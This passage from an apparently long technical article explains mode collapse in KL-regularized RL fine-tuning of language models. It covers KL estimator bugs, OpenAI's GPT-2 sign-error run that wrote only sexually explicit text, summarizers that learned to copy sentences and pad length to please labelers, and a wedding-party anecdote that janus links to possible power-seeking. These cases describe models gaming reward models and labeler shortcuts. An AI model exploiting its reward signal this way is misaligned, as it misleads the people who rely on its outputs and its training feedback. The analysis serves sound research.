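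*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula but is much more pessimistic. It concludes that, with common settings, the ideal result usually isn't "multimodal", meaning that some high-reward outputs don't have a high probability.

When β is small, even a small difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, makes that output exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as the other at the optimum. A reward model's scores are never accurate enough to justify such a large ratio. An entropy bonus of the same strength has the same effect.

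Equal rewards cause a different difficulty. In mathematics training, every correct answer typically earns 1, so the exponential cancels and

π*(a) / π*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b)

If the base model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, that ratio stays the same after training, whatever the penalty's strength, β.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which output is more likely after training. In one simulation, the more likely of two good outputs has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the less likely one has a reward of 1 and a base log-probability of −5.95. They become equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The output with the higher reward is more likely when β is below that value, and the one with the higher base probability is more likely when β is above it. With many good outputs, there is generally no single β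 that makes them all equally likely.

The two papers disagree partly about what variety means, but their mathematics does not conflict. For Korbak and colleagues, success means preserving the base model's distribution except where there is evidence against it, so keeping a ratio of 99 to 1 between two correct methods is right. GX-Chen and colleagues define the same result as a failure because one correct method remains rare. Their paper's title is misleading in this case, because the ideal result removes wrong answers without narrowing the choice among correct ones any further than the base model already had.

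The penalty maintains diversity when β is large, but when β is small and rewards are unequal, the optimum can be close to a single output. Korbak and colleagues' general claim that the penalty maintains diversity is therefore too strong for settings in common use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty a more modest role. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

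### When training goes further than its target

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They varied β from 0.001 to 0.03. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, most often 1, which the base model already preferred.

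This is a clear collapse, but the formula for the optimum explains only part of it. With equal rewards, π* keeps the base model's ratio of ones to twos, so a model that gives only ones has moved past the optimum, unless the base model almost never gave a two. And if most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, some must have settled on 2, even though the optimum keeps 2 less likely than 1. Random drift in policy-gradient training better explains those runs, since a penalty with β at 0.001 is too weak to reverse it.

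Korbak and colleagues, writing before this experiment, separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and training can fail at either. A β so small that one theme makes up 99.9% of the optimum is a bad choice of target. In the runs that produced only twos, the target included both answers, but training failed to approximate it. An outside practitioner's music models, trained with OpenAI's code, also collapsed despite a KL penalty, so knowing that a penalty was used is not enough to tell which step failed.

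The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose changes the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks out the outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, finds the one among them that the base model considers most likely, z, and replaces the reward of each good output y with

r(z) + β ( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) )

If the base model gives a one four times as often as a two and β is 0.01, MARA leaves the reward for a one at 1 and raises the reward for a two to 1.014. This small bonus makes both answers equally likely at the optimum, because dividing it by β multiplies the two's probability by four relative to the one's. In the experiment, many runs with MARA ended close to an even split and still gave correctly formatted answers.

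MARA helped less with open-ended answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations from a public dataset and counted how many distinct responses it gave to creative questions. The base model averaged 4.0, ordinary training 3.9 and the better version of MARA 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with ordinary training, and MARA did not bring it back up. Variety of wording rose in all the trained models. Karouzos and colleagues also found more varied wording alongside less varied meaning in Olmo 3.

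### Reverse and forward KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and some researchers blame collapse on the direction used in the penalty. The usual penalty, KL(π, ρ), known in this literature as reverse KL, averages over text from the tuned model. Forward KL, KL(ρ, π), averages over text from the base model.

Reverse KL and forward KL react to different changes. In the example, a model that writes sea stories 99.9% of the time has a reverse KL of 4.6 nats and a forward KL of 6.8. If the share of all other themes falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, reverse KL stays at 4.6 but forward KL rises to 13.6. Reverse KL hardly changes when kinds of text that the base model used to write disappear, because the tuned model no longer produces any samples of them.

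For new kinds of output, reverse KL is more sensitive than forward KL. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a base model whose outputs follow a bell curve and a tuned model that has drifted slightly from it. When 5% of the tuned model's outputs then move to a new peak six standard deviations away, forward KL rises only from 0.04 to 0.09, while reverse KL rises from 0.04 to 0.75. Moving the new peak further away increases reverse KL more but barely changes forward KL. This fits the GPT-2 results, where the reverse penalty kept out strings that the base model would hardly ever write. The penalty offers much less protection against a theme that the base model already writes about.

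In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse of GRPO and similar methods to reverse KL. They argue that minimising it reinforces the first high-reward solution found in training and stops the search for others. This draws on a standard intuition that minimising reverse KL concentrates a model on a single mode, while minimising forward KL makes it cover all of them.

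GX-Chen and colleagues object that the intuition comes from cases where the model is too simple to represent the target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks settles on one peak under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. A more flexible model can reproduce both peaks, and must do so to bring either divergence to zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives an example in which a suitably chosen reward makes the optimum under a reverse KL penalty exactly a mixture of two peaks. Language models are flexible, so an optimum with many peaks is possible. Li and colleagues' explanation may still hold for training before it reaches the optimum.

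The confusion arises partly because the same training procedure involves two divergences. One is the penalty, which measures distance from the base model ρ. The other is the distance from the target π*, which training reduces as it raises J_β. A lecture accompanying the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* explains that the second divergence has its direction because the model trains on its own samples, and that raising J_β is equivalent to reducing this divergence only when the penalty is present.

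Replacing the penalty with forward KL therefore changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ideal result becomes

π_fwd(y) = β ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the sea stories, the two formulas give these shares:

| β | Sea stories with reverse KL | Sea stories with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 67% |
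| 0.5 | 80% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 92% |

The same β does not mean the same penalty strength in both columns, because it multiplies different quantities, so the useful comparison is how each column changes. As β decreases, the share left for other themes shrinks roughly in proportion to β with forward KL, but exponentially with reverse KL. Forward KL therefore preserves more of the other themes when the penalty is weak, though one theme can still dominate. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio under either penalty. In the experiment with ones and twos, ordinary training with forward KL also failed.

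*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that forward KL kept entropy higher when training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, but that reverse KL gave better results. The paper suggests that the extra entropy was more than mathematical reasoning could use. More variety does not always help, though this result is weak evidence about creative writing.

Reverse KL may also help a model keep its existing skills. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, training on examples corresponds to forward KL and can pull probability away from old skills to cover the new data. Reinforcement learning can move the outputs it samples towards a higher reward and leave the rest of the model's knowledge alone. But a model could keep its skills across all tasks and still give only one answer to each question. Other researchers, including Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), consider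 divergences other than forward and reverse KL.

### Errors in the penalty itself

All these formulas assume that the training program applies the penalty correctly. The program can't sum over every possible text, so it estimates the KL divergence from the tokens the model generates. Research from 2025 found that several common ways of making this estimate don't produce the intended training signal.

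Two estimators are popular. K1 is the logarithm of π/ρ for the sampled token. K3 uses the inverse ratio, s = ρ/π, and equals s − 1 − log s. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the tuned model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the base model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14 nats, the correct KL divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative, which makes it attractive as a measurement.

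An accurate estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong update. Training changes the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each token and how often the model samples that token. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in sampling, while adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly, accounts only for the change in the estimates.

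For K1, the changes in the estimates cancel out on average. In the example with two tokens, a small increase in one token's logit raises its log-probability by as much as it lowers the other's, and the model samples both equally often. A K1 penalty in the loss therefore has no average effect and does not move the model towards the base model. K1 does give the correct update when it is part of the reward.

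Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Place | Correct update on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

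Shah and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that accuracy on test problems broke down, and they did not measure whether the answers lost variety. Their results still show that a faulty KL term can damage the model it was supposed to protect. K3 in the reward failed at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models. With β at 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%.

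GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that, on average, this gives the same update as a forward KL penalty calculated separately for each token. Many developers who intended to use reverse KL have therefore been using something closer to forward KL. This complicates the claim that reverse KL causes GRPO to collapse, at least if the claim is about the penalty.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that such errors may affect widely used open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem in GRPO to choosing a formula because it estimates the divergence well, without considering how it behaves as a loss.

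None of the four combinations is exact when the training text comes from an older version of the model, as it often does in large runs that generate and train at the same time. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that using the ordinary update on such text doesn't lead to π*. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how to reweight the samples for each form of the penalty. An inexact penalty can still help. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with delayed updates, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without any KL term.

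OpenAI's GPT-2 code subtracted K1 from the reward, which is correct for freshly sampled text. Making four passes over each batch left the later updates slightly inexact, but PPO's clipping limited how far the model could move during those passes. An error in the estimator is therefore unlikely to explain what the GPT-2 models wrote.

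## How did a sign error make GPT-2 write only sexually explicit text?

The KL penalty allows a model to write fluently about a single theme if the base model already writes about it occasionally. One of OpenAI's GPT-2 runs produced such a model. Ziegler and colleagues describe the run in a paragraph of their paper headed "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". OpenAI repeated the paragraph almost word for word in its post of September 19, 2019.

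The bug came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. It flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model trained towards negative sentiment while the penalty still kept its language natural. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocuous the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed only after the run had finished.

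### Which signs changed

The published account is brief, and its wording about the signs is confusing. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. That would be wrong if "the reward" meant only the reward model's score, r, because the penalty would still be in place and should keep the text fluent. If the bug had flipped r and the penalty once each, the penalty would have become a bonus for leaving ordinary language, and the model should have produced gibberish.

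The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole quantity R, including the penalty. Negating all of it gives

−R = −r + β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Flipping the sign of the penalty a second time then gives

−r − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

A model that maximises this produces the text that labelers like least among the texts the base model might plausibly write. This explanation is a reconstruction, because neither the paper nor the post includes the faulty lines, but it fits both the remark about incoherent text and the fluent result. OpenAI's released code covers only offline training of the 124M model, so it may never have contained those lines.

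The first of the two formulas would have led to a collapse of a different kind. KL divergence is a convex function of the tuned model's probabilities, and adding the average of −r, which is linear, keeps the total convex. A convex function has its maximum at an extreme point, which here means a model that always gives the same output. For a model that always writes y, the formula comes to

−r(y) − β log ρ(y)

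The second term grows as y becomes less likely under the base model. If β is 0.15 and a continuation has 24 tokens, the term is about 2.5 when the base model gives each token a probability of one half, and about 50 when it gives each token a probability of one in a million. Since the scores of ordinary text have a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 50 would outweigh almost any score. The optimum would be one extremely improbable string, whether or not labelers disliked it.

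The program that adjusted β during the main writing runs would have made this worse. It raised β when the model moved too far from the base model. With the penalty's sign reversed, a higher β would have given the model a larger bonus for moving further away.

| Quantity to maximise | Text that earns the most |
|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text that labelers like |
| r + β log(π/ρ) | Text the base model would hardly ever write |
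| −r + β log(π/ρ) | Text the base model would hardly ever write |
| −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text that labelers dislike |

One possible explanation for how a single edit flipped two signs is that it confused rewards, which training should raise, with costs, which it should lower. Suppose a programmer rewrites the penalty as a cost, +β log(π/ρ), but another part of the program still adds it to r. If the program then treats the sum as a cost and negates it, the result is −r − β log(π/ρ).

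A sign error is easy to miss. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the released code describes the per-token penalty as β times the difference in log-probabilities, added to the score, and omits the minus sign in the paper's formula. The reconstruction closely matched OpenAI's learning curves, so the mistake is probably only in the description. In its example, with a score of 0.4 and β at 0.15, the correct total is 0.36 and the total with the wrong sign is 0.44. The wrong total doesn't look suspicious, and the difference becomes obvious only after training has changed the model a lot.

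### Why one category became the target

The labelers' instructions for the sentiment task explain why a model trained towards negative sentiment wrote sexually explicit text rather than text about grief, fear or anger. Labelers had to choose the most positive and happy continuation, judging by the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events. Under a separate rule, they had to treat "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content" as strongly negative, and not choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude. The instructions for the description task contain no such rule, which is another reason to think that the incident happened on the sentiment task.

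Mood is a matter of degree, and labelers often disagreed about it. A gloomy continuation could still be the best of four if the other three were worse. The rule about explicit text, by contrast, asked labelers never to choose it, and the reward model's loss turns "never" into a very low score. If a continuation with score s competes with three neutral ones that score 0, the reward model predicts that a labeler will choose it with probability

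exp(s) / ( exp(s) + 3 )

A gloomy continuation needs a score of about −1.1 to match labelers choosing it 10% of the time, −3.5 for 1%, and −5.8 for 0.1%. The loss sets no lower limit on scores, so a category that labelers reliably reject ends up scored far below everything else, even though the instruction contains no number.

The formula for the optimum shows what happens when the signs flip. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the base model writes four kinds of text, with the shares and illustrative scores below. For the last column, suppose also that labelers would treat explicit text as neutral without the special rule.

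| Kind of text | Score r | Base model | Intended training | Flipped signs | Flipped signs, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 20% | 71% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Neutral | 0 | 59% | 28% | 1.8% | 28% |
| Gloomy | −1 | 20% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 70% |
| Explicit | −4 | 1% | 0.0002% | 93% | 0.5% |

With flipped signs and no rule, the model mostly writes gloomy stories, but about three in ten are still neutral or cheerful. With the rule, explicit text, which is otherwise rare, gets four times the reward of gloomy stories. At a β of 0.25, it would make up 99.99% of the output. During intended training, the exact score of explicit text hardly matters because the category almost disappears anyway. The sign error turned the lowest score into the highest, so the safeguard against explicit text trained the model to produce it.

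The base model also had to produce some explicit text for training to reinforce. If 1% of its continuations were explicit, a first batch of 1,024 would contain about ten. Their flipped reward would be far above average, so training would immediately make such text more likely. This fits the statement that the model learned quickly, although the published account gives no figure for how common explicit text was at the start.

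Two details remain unexplained. The rule also covered other offensive content, yet Ziegler and colleagues mention only sexually explicit text. Perhaps the base model wrote such text more often than other offensive material, or the reward model gave it lower scores. Ziegler and colleagues also refer to "very low ratings", but in the published method labelers only picked the best of four samples. The incident may date from the earlier version that used ratings from 1 to 10, or the phrase may be imprecise. The difference matters for the mechanism because, on a scale that stops at 1, very gloomy text could also receive the lowest rating, and explicit text would then stand out less.

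A hand-written rule also gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place. If the bug negated that score too, a model could have received +1 just by avoiding periods. It would still have received a higher reward for text that had the period in the right place and scored well below −1 before the negation.

### What the sources leave out

Neither account gives the size of the model, the length of the run, the strength of the penalty or the number of labels. Any of these may have differed from the main experiments. OpenAI published no samples from the faulty run, although the paper's appendix includes samples from many other models.

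Without samples, nobody outside the project can tell how varied the output was. The account shows that the model collapsed onto one theme across prompts, but its continuations could have been thousands of different sentences or slight variations on a few. At the optimum, a penalty with the right sign keeps equally scored texts in their original proportions, which suggests variety within the theme. But if the reward model scored a few phrases even lower than the rest, the model could have concentrated on those under a weak penalty.

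Ziegler and colleagues also don't say whether labelers were judging the model's text while it trained, but their proposed remedy suggests that labelers were. They write that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers halt production when they see a defect, could have prevented the outcome "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic training process". A labeler could have done this only by seeing text from the run in progress. In the appendix, the researchers add that they initially believed online collection would be crucial. It is therefore reasonable to infer that labels were collected live, though the proposal could also describe how a future system should work.

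If people were labeling text during training, their disapproval would have made the problem worse. For ordinary training queries, all four continuations came from the current model, so a labeler might have seen four explicit texts while under instructions to choose none of them. Runs with live labeling also included validation queries, with two continuations from the base model and two from the tuned model. Labelers following the rule would have picked one from the base model nearly every time. The researchers added these choices to the reward model's training data, which would have trained it to score explicit text even lower. The flipped sign would then have turned each lower score into a higher reward.

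The same validation queries could have exposed the bug. They measured how often the tuned model beat the base model, and in this run that figure should have dropped towards zero. An automatic check that stopped training when the figure fell far below 50% would have caught the error even with no one awake. But the quantity that training maximised would have risen as in a normal run, because the bug had changed what it measured.

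### What a cord could have done

In an online run, labelers could already hold up training indirectly. The program paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, so it would have stopped if all of them had refused to answer. One worried labeler could not have stopped it alone, because the others would have kept answering, but the cord would have let a single person stop training.

Scale AI mixed in questions with known answers and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. These checks were meant to catch careless labelers. A labeler who correctly rejected one explicit text after another would have passed, and the run would have continued. Ziegler and colleagues report that drops in the quality of the labels also often went unnoticed until after training had ended.

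A cord that lets labelers stop training could lead to needless stops if each labeler sees only a few samples. GPT-2 produced some odd or offensive text before any feedback training, so one bad continuation would be a poor reason to stop a run. A labeler who saw the same forbidden theme in continuations of a dozen unrelated excerpts would have a much better reason. The cord also works only if someone reads the output during training. In an offline run, only an automatic check or a researcher who looks at samples could stop training.

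### How later accounts changed the story

Rational Animations' video *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024) brought the incident to a wider audience. According to its description, the researchers were trying to make GPT-2 "as helpful and ethical as possible" and someone accidentally flipped a single minus sign. The narrator calls the mistake a typo.

The paper describes a narrower aim than the video does. The model was supposed to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way, and explicit text came up only in a rule added for labelers. OpenAI did present the wider project as safety work, so the video's version has some basis, but OpenAI did not try to teach this model ethics in general. The paper attributes the bug to a refactor and mentions two reversed signs. One deleted minus sign could have reversed both if the program used the same line in two places. The narrator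 presents this as a plausible explanation and acknowledges that OpenAI has not revealed the details.

The online forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* opens with a post that cites OpenAI's account and asks whether a similar error in a far more capable system could produce an outcome worse than human extinction. One commenter who had often made sign errors replied that the system usually just fails to learn. This commenter saw less than a one in a million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Another commenter also arrived at about one in a million, based partly on the fact that such an error had already happened at a major AI company. This commenter argued that even that chance was too high for so bad an outcome and deserved more attention.

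Another reply in the discussion says that reversing an objective produces the worst outcome only if the system has an accurate description of what people value and can optimise it well. The GPT-2 case met both conditions, because the reward model had learned what labelers rejected most and the restored penalty kept the text fluent enough for that to matter. Most sign errors fail to meet at least one condition, so they tend to end in gibberish or no learning. A better reward model would make a reversed sign more dangerous, since it would identify more accurately what to avoid.

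The participants also disagreed about whether people would catch the error in time. One argued that it becomes clear very early in training. GPT-2's text probably did make it clear early, since a handful of continuations would have been enough to show the theme, but the researchers saw none until training was over.

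## Why did the summarization models settle on copying?

Training moved the summarization models towards what labelers chose, without the sign error that had pushed another model towards what labelers rejected. Even so, they ended up with almost only one way of writing a summary, which was to copy whole sentences from the source.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their main summarization models on 60,000 labels each. For comparison, they also trained a supervised model on the human-written reference summaries that come with both datasets, then gave a copy of it feedback training. The table combines their results with the shares of new sentences in OpenAI's 2019 post. The researchers checked summaries of 30 articles or posts from each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

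| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Feedback training only | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised, then feedback | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |

One of the printed samples summarizes a Reddit post about the singer Emma Blackery. The model skipped the post's opening remark about YouTube comments and copied the start of the next paragraph, dropping only the word "complicated" from a sentence about death metal. A count of exact matches would treat that sentence as new, so the 71% figure may understate the copying. The summary also omitted the writer's jealousy of the singer, a main theme of the second half of the post.

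In comparisons on 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles, with three labelers voting on each, labelers preferred the copying models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries, choosing those sentences 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, gave a different ranking from the labelers. The model with both kinds of training averaged 12.5 on Reddit and 31.6 on news, ahead of the copying models at 11.2 and 28.7. Labelers preferred the copying models to that model 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news.

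### How copying became the norm

Under the labelers' instructions, a good summary was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that didn't appear in the text or, for news, quotations that didn't appear verbatim. The instructions didn't mention copying, but a copied sentence couldn't break either rule about bad summaries, while any paraphrase risked adding information that wasn't in the text.

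The base model's paraphrases were also very unreliable. Suppose that one in ten of its summaries was a copy and that every copy was accurate. About 11% of its paraphrases would then have been accurate, since only 20% of all its summaries were. About a third of all sets of four would have contained at least one copy. In a set with one copy and three paraphrases, the copy would have had a 70% chance of being the only accurate option. A conscientious labeler would have chosen the copy most of the time, without using any shortcut.

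The reward model learned from these choices, and even a modest preference for copying would have been enough. At the optimum, if copying has an advantage of d in the score, training multiplies its odds by exp(d/β). On news, the share of copied sentences rose from 8.3% to 97.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 430. With β at 0.1, that takes an advantage of 0.6. On Reddit, the share rose from 3.7% to 71%, which multiplies the odds by about 64. With β at 0.03, that takes an advantage of only 0.12. Both advantages are less than one standard deviation of the base model's scores. These estimates are rough, because the reward model scored whole summaries rather than sentences, and a run that stopped short of the optimum would have needed a larger advantage.

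Online data collection then used the model's own summaries, so once a model copied most of the time, labelers answering an ordinary query chose among four copies. Their choices could teach the reward model which sentences to copy, but not whether to copy at all. Only the validation queries still compared the tuned model with the base model. Labelers preferred the final models to the base model 96% of the time on Reddit and 91% on news, so their answers to these queries probably taught the reward model to favor copying even more.

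### Which sentences the models copied

The models rarely copied a source's opening words when those words were a preamble. News summaries began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a preamble, identified by a colon within the first three words. On Reddit, the rate fell from 28.3% to 0.2% for posts that began with a word such as "hi" or "okay".

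This selectiveness is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because the base model skipped preambles too. It copied the first three words of 10.4% of all news articles but only 1.0% of those with a preamble. There were 297 articles with a preamble, so the two models differ by about one article. Rewarding copying in general could have produced the same pattern, since the base model already avoided preambles. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that the reward model learned to do more than reward copying.

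The starting point mattered much more. When feedback training followed supervised training, it did not lead to nearly complete copying. The share of copied sentences rose only from 3% to 6% on Reddit and from 16% to 30% on news, so the odds of copying roughly doubled instead of rising 64-fold or 430-fold. On news, copying may have had less of an advantage because the supervised model's own wording was more often accurate. That explanation doesn't work for Reddit, where the supervised model was accurate in only 8 of 30 cases.

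### An honest route or a shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues suggest two explanations. Copying may have been the easiest way to be accurate. The base model's occasional copies were true, so training reinforced them, producing a model that "at least does not lie". Alternatively, labelers may have mainly looked for copying because it is very easy to check. OpenAI describes the labelers' rule of thumb as "if the summary copies, then select it".

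The main evidence for the shortcut is how often labelers rejected the human-written summaries. The researchers considered these summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy alone can't explain the rejections. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% of the time on news.

Some of that preference may have other causes. Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own posts, and not always seriously. The one for the Emma Blackery post was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The models' summaries also had to be 55 to 75 tokens long before labelers saw them, while the references could be much shorter. A labeler who wanted more detail would often have chosen the model's version without checking whether it was a copy.

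The shortcut also doesn't easily explain why labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the model's summary, since both were almost entirely copied. News articles usually put the main facts first, so labelers may have been judging the content. But the opening is also the quickest part to check. The narrower result on Reddit may be an accident of one training run, because results varied a lot between runs. For example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

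Agreement rates give a weak hint of a shared habit among the labelers. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two labelers picked the same one 46% of the time, but a labeler and an author did so only 38% of the time. Two authors agreed 61% of the time, and random picking would give 25%. On the sentiment task, labelers agreed less with each other (38%) than with the authors (44%). So the labelers may have had a criterion for summaries that the authors didn't share. The margins of error, 2 points for pairs of labelers and 5 for the other pairs, are too wide to settle this, and the test used only text from the base model, which rarely copied. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labelers, but its detailed table assigns those figures to pairs of labelers.)

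The two interpretations are compatible. The need for accuracy explains how the models could settle on copying when the alternatives were mostly false. If labelers were using a shortcut, that would help explain why they also preferred copies to accurate summaries written by people.

### Why the labeling system missed it

Online data collection made it hard to detect whether labelers were taking the shortcut of always picking the copied summary. Scale AI tested its freelancers with questions that used text from the base model, so as the tuned model changed, they could tell the test questions from the real ones. Even without spotting the tests, a labeler who always picked the copy might have passed, because the copy was usually a sound choice in the base model's text. Some of a poor labeler's answers could also have trained the reward model before Scale identified that person.

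The task was also difficult because each of the four summaries might have a different fault, such as a wrong name or a missing point, and honest labelers could disagree about which was worst. Disagreement therefore didn't reliably show that a labeler had been careless.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed two remedies. Researchers could collect labels in large batches and train the model against a fixed reward model between batches, which would leave time to check the labelers' work. Researchers could also ask people to describe a summary's faults or suggest a correction instead of choosing the best one.

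*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested something close to the second idea. The model revised its summaries using written feedback, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, after training that used only 100 samples of feedback. The experiment used GPT-3, a far larger model than GPT-2, so comparing the 100 samples with the 60,000 labels gives little evidence about the value of a single written comment. The preference rate also doesn't measure how much the summaries copied.

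### What changed in 2020

In OpenAI's follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers switched to collecting labels in large batches and retraining their models between them. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time. The company also managed them much more closely. According to OpenAI's post on the project, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by hurrying. Researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers' own.

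Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random picking gives 50% with two options, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. One way to adjust is to subtract the chance rate and divide by the largest possible improvement on it. For Reddit summaries, labeler–researcher agreement then rises from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement among researchers barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.46. The adjustment is crude, since the summaries also came from different models, but it suggests labelers had moved much closer to the researchers' idea of quality.

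The models trained on feedback copied less than the pretrained models, as measured by the overlap of word pairs with the source. This was the reverse of the pattern in 2019. They still copied more from news articles than from Reddit posts. The decline can't be credited to better labeling alone, because the new models were also larger and started from supervised training. In 2019, supervised training had been enough to limit copying to 6% and 30%, even with the old labeling system.

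The new labelers' judgments also help interpret the old ones. On news, the new labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. In the most lopsided cases, the researchers found that many references omitted a key point or included information that wasn't in the article, so the 2019 labelers may have had good reasons for some of their choices on news. But on Reddit, the new labelers gave copied openings low scores, so the 97% preference for such openings in 2019 looks more like the result of a shortcut.

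Even with closer management of the labelers, the models converged on another simple feature, length. The new labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write the longest ones allowed. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, but only 65% after the researchers controlled for length.

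## Why would every story end at a wedding party?

Labelers at least favored copying and extra length, but a tuned model can also converge on a kind of output simply because the reward model overrates it. The best-known example is an OpenAI model that steered every story to a wedding party, though the evidence for it is anecdotal.

### A second-hand account

According to janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), OpenAI researchers accidentally over-optimized a GPT model for positive sentiment while Paul Christiano worked there. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The transition to the party usually made sense, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. janus heard this from Christiano, who led the OpenAI team behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and introduces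 the retelling as "something like this".

The post includes no samples from this model and doesn't give its size or the strength of any KL penalty. The researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and Christiano knew of no further investigation at OpenAI. Nothing in the anecdote connects the model to the GPT-2 sentiment models that Ziegler and colleagues trained. Those models learned to write 24-token continuations, which leave little room for a story to reach a wedding.

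The wedding run produced fluent text, so it probably either used a KL penalty or stopped before the text became unreadable.

### One ending for every opening

Christiano gave a likely explanation in a comment under the post. The reward came from a weak sentiment predictor, which probably rated weddings as positive with much more confidence than other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending however the story began.

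Suppose the reward is the log odds that a text is positive, as in the 2019 mock sentiment task, and the predictor gives a wedding a 99.9% chance of being positive and a promotion at work 99%. Few readers would care about that difference, but the rewards are 6.9 and 4.6. With β at 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of a wedding relative to a promotion by about 100, and with β at 0.25 by about 10,000. The model is trained to raise the predictor's confidence that a text is happy, as if that confidence measured how happy the text is.

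The opening of the story has little effect on this reward, because a wedding is a happy event after almost any beginning. Christiano contrasted this with a model trained to do what users ask. That model's reward depends on the request, so different prompts should lead to different highest-reward answers.

The same comment mentions a limitation of reward models in general. The score r(x, y) depends only on one prompt and one continuation, whereas people's preferences often depend on what else the model writes. A reader might enjoy the first wedding and be tired of them by the tenth, but the reward model would give both the same score.

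janus was more interested in the section break, and suggested that it might be an example of power-seeking, since a break frees the model from the constraints of the story so far. janus predicted that breaks would be more common when the prompt offered no short, plausible way to a wedding, and also when training went further.

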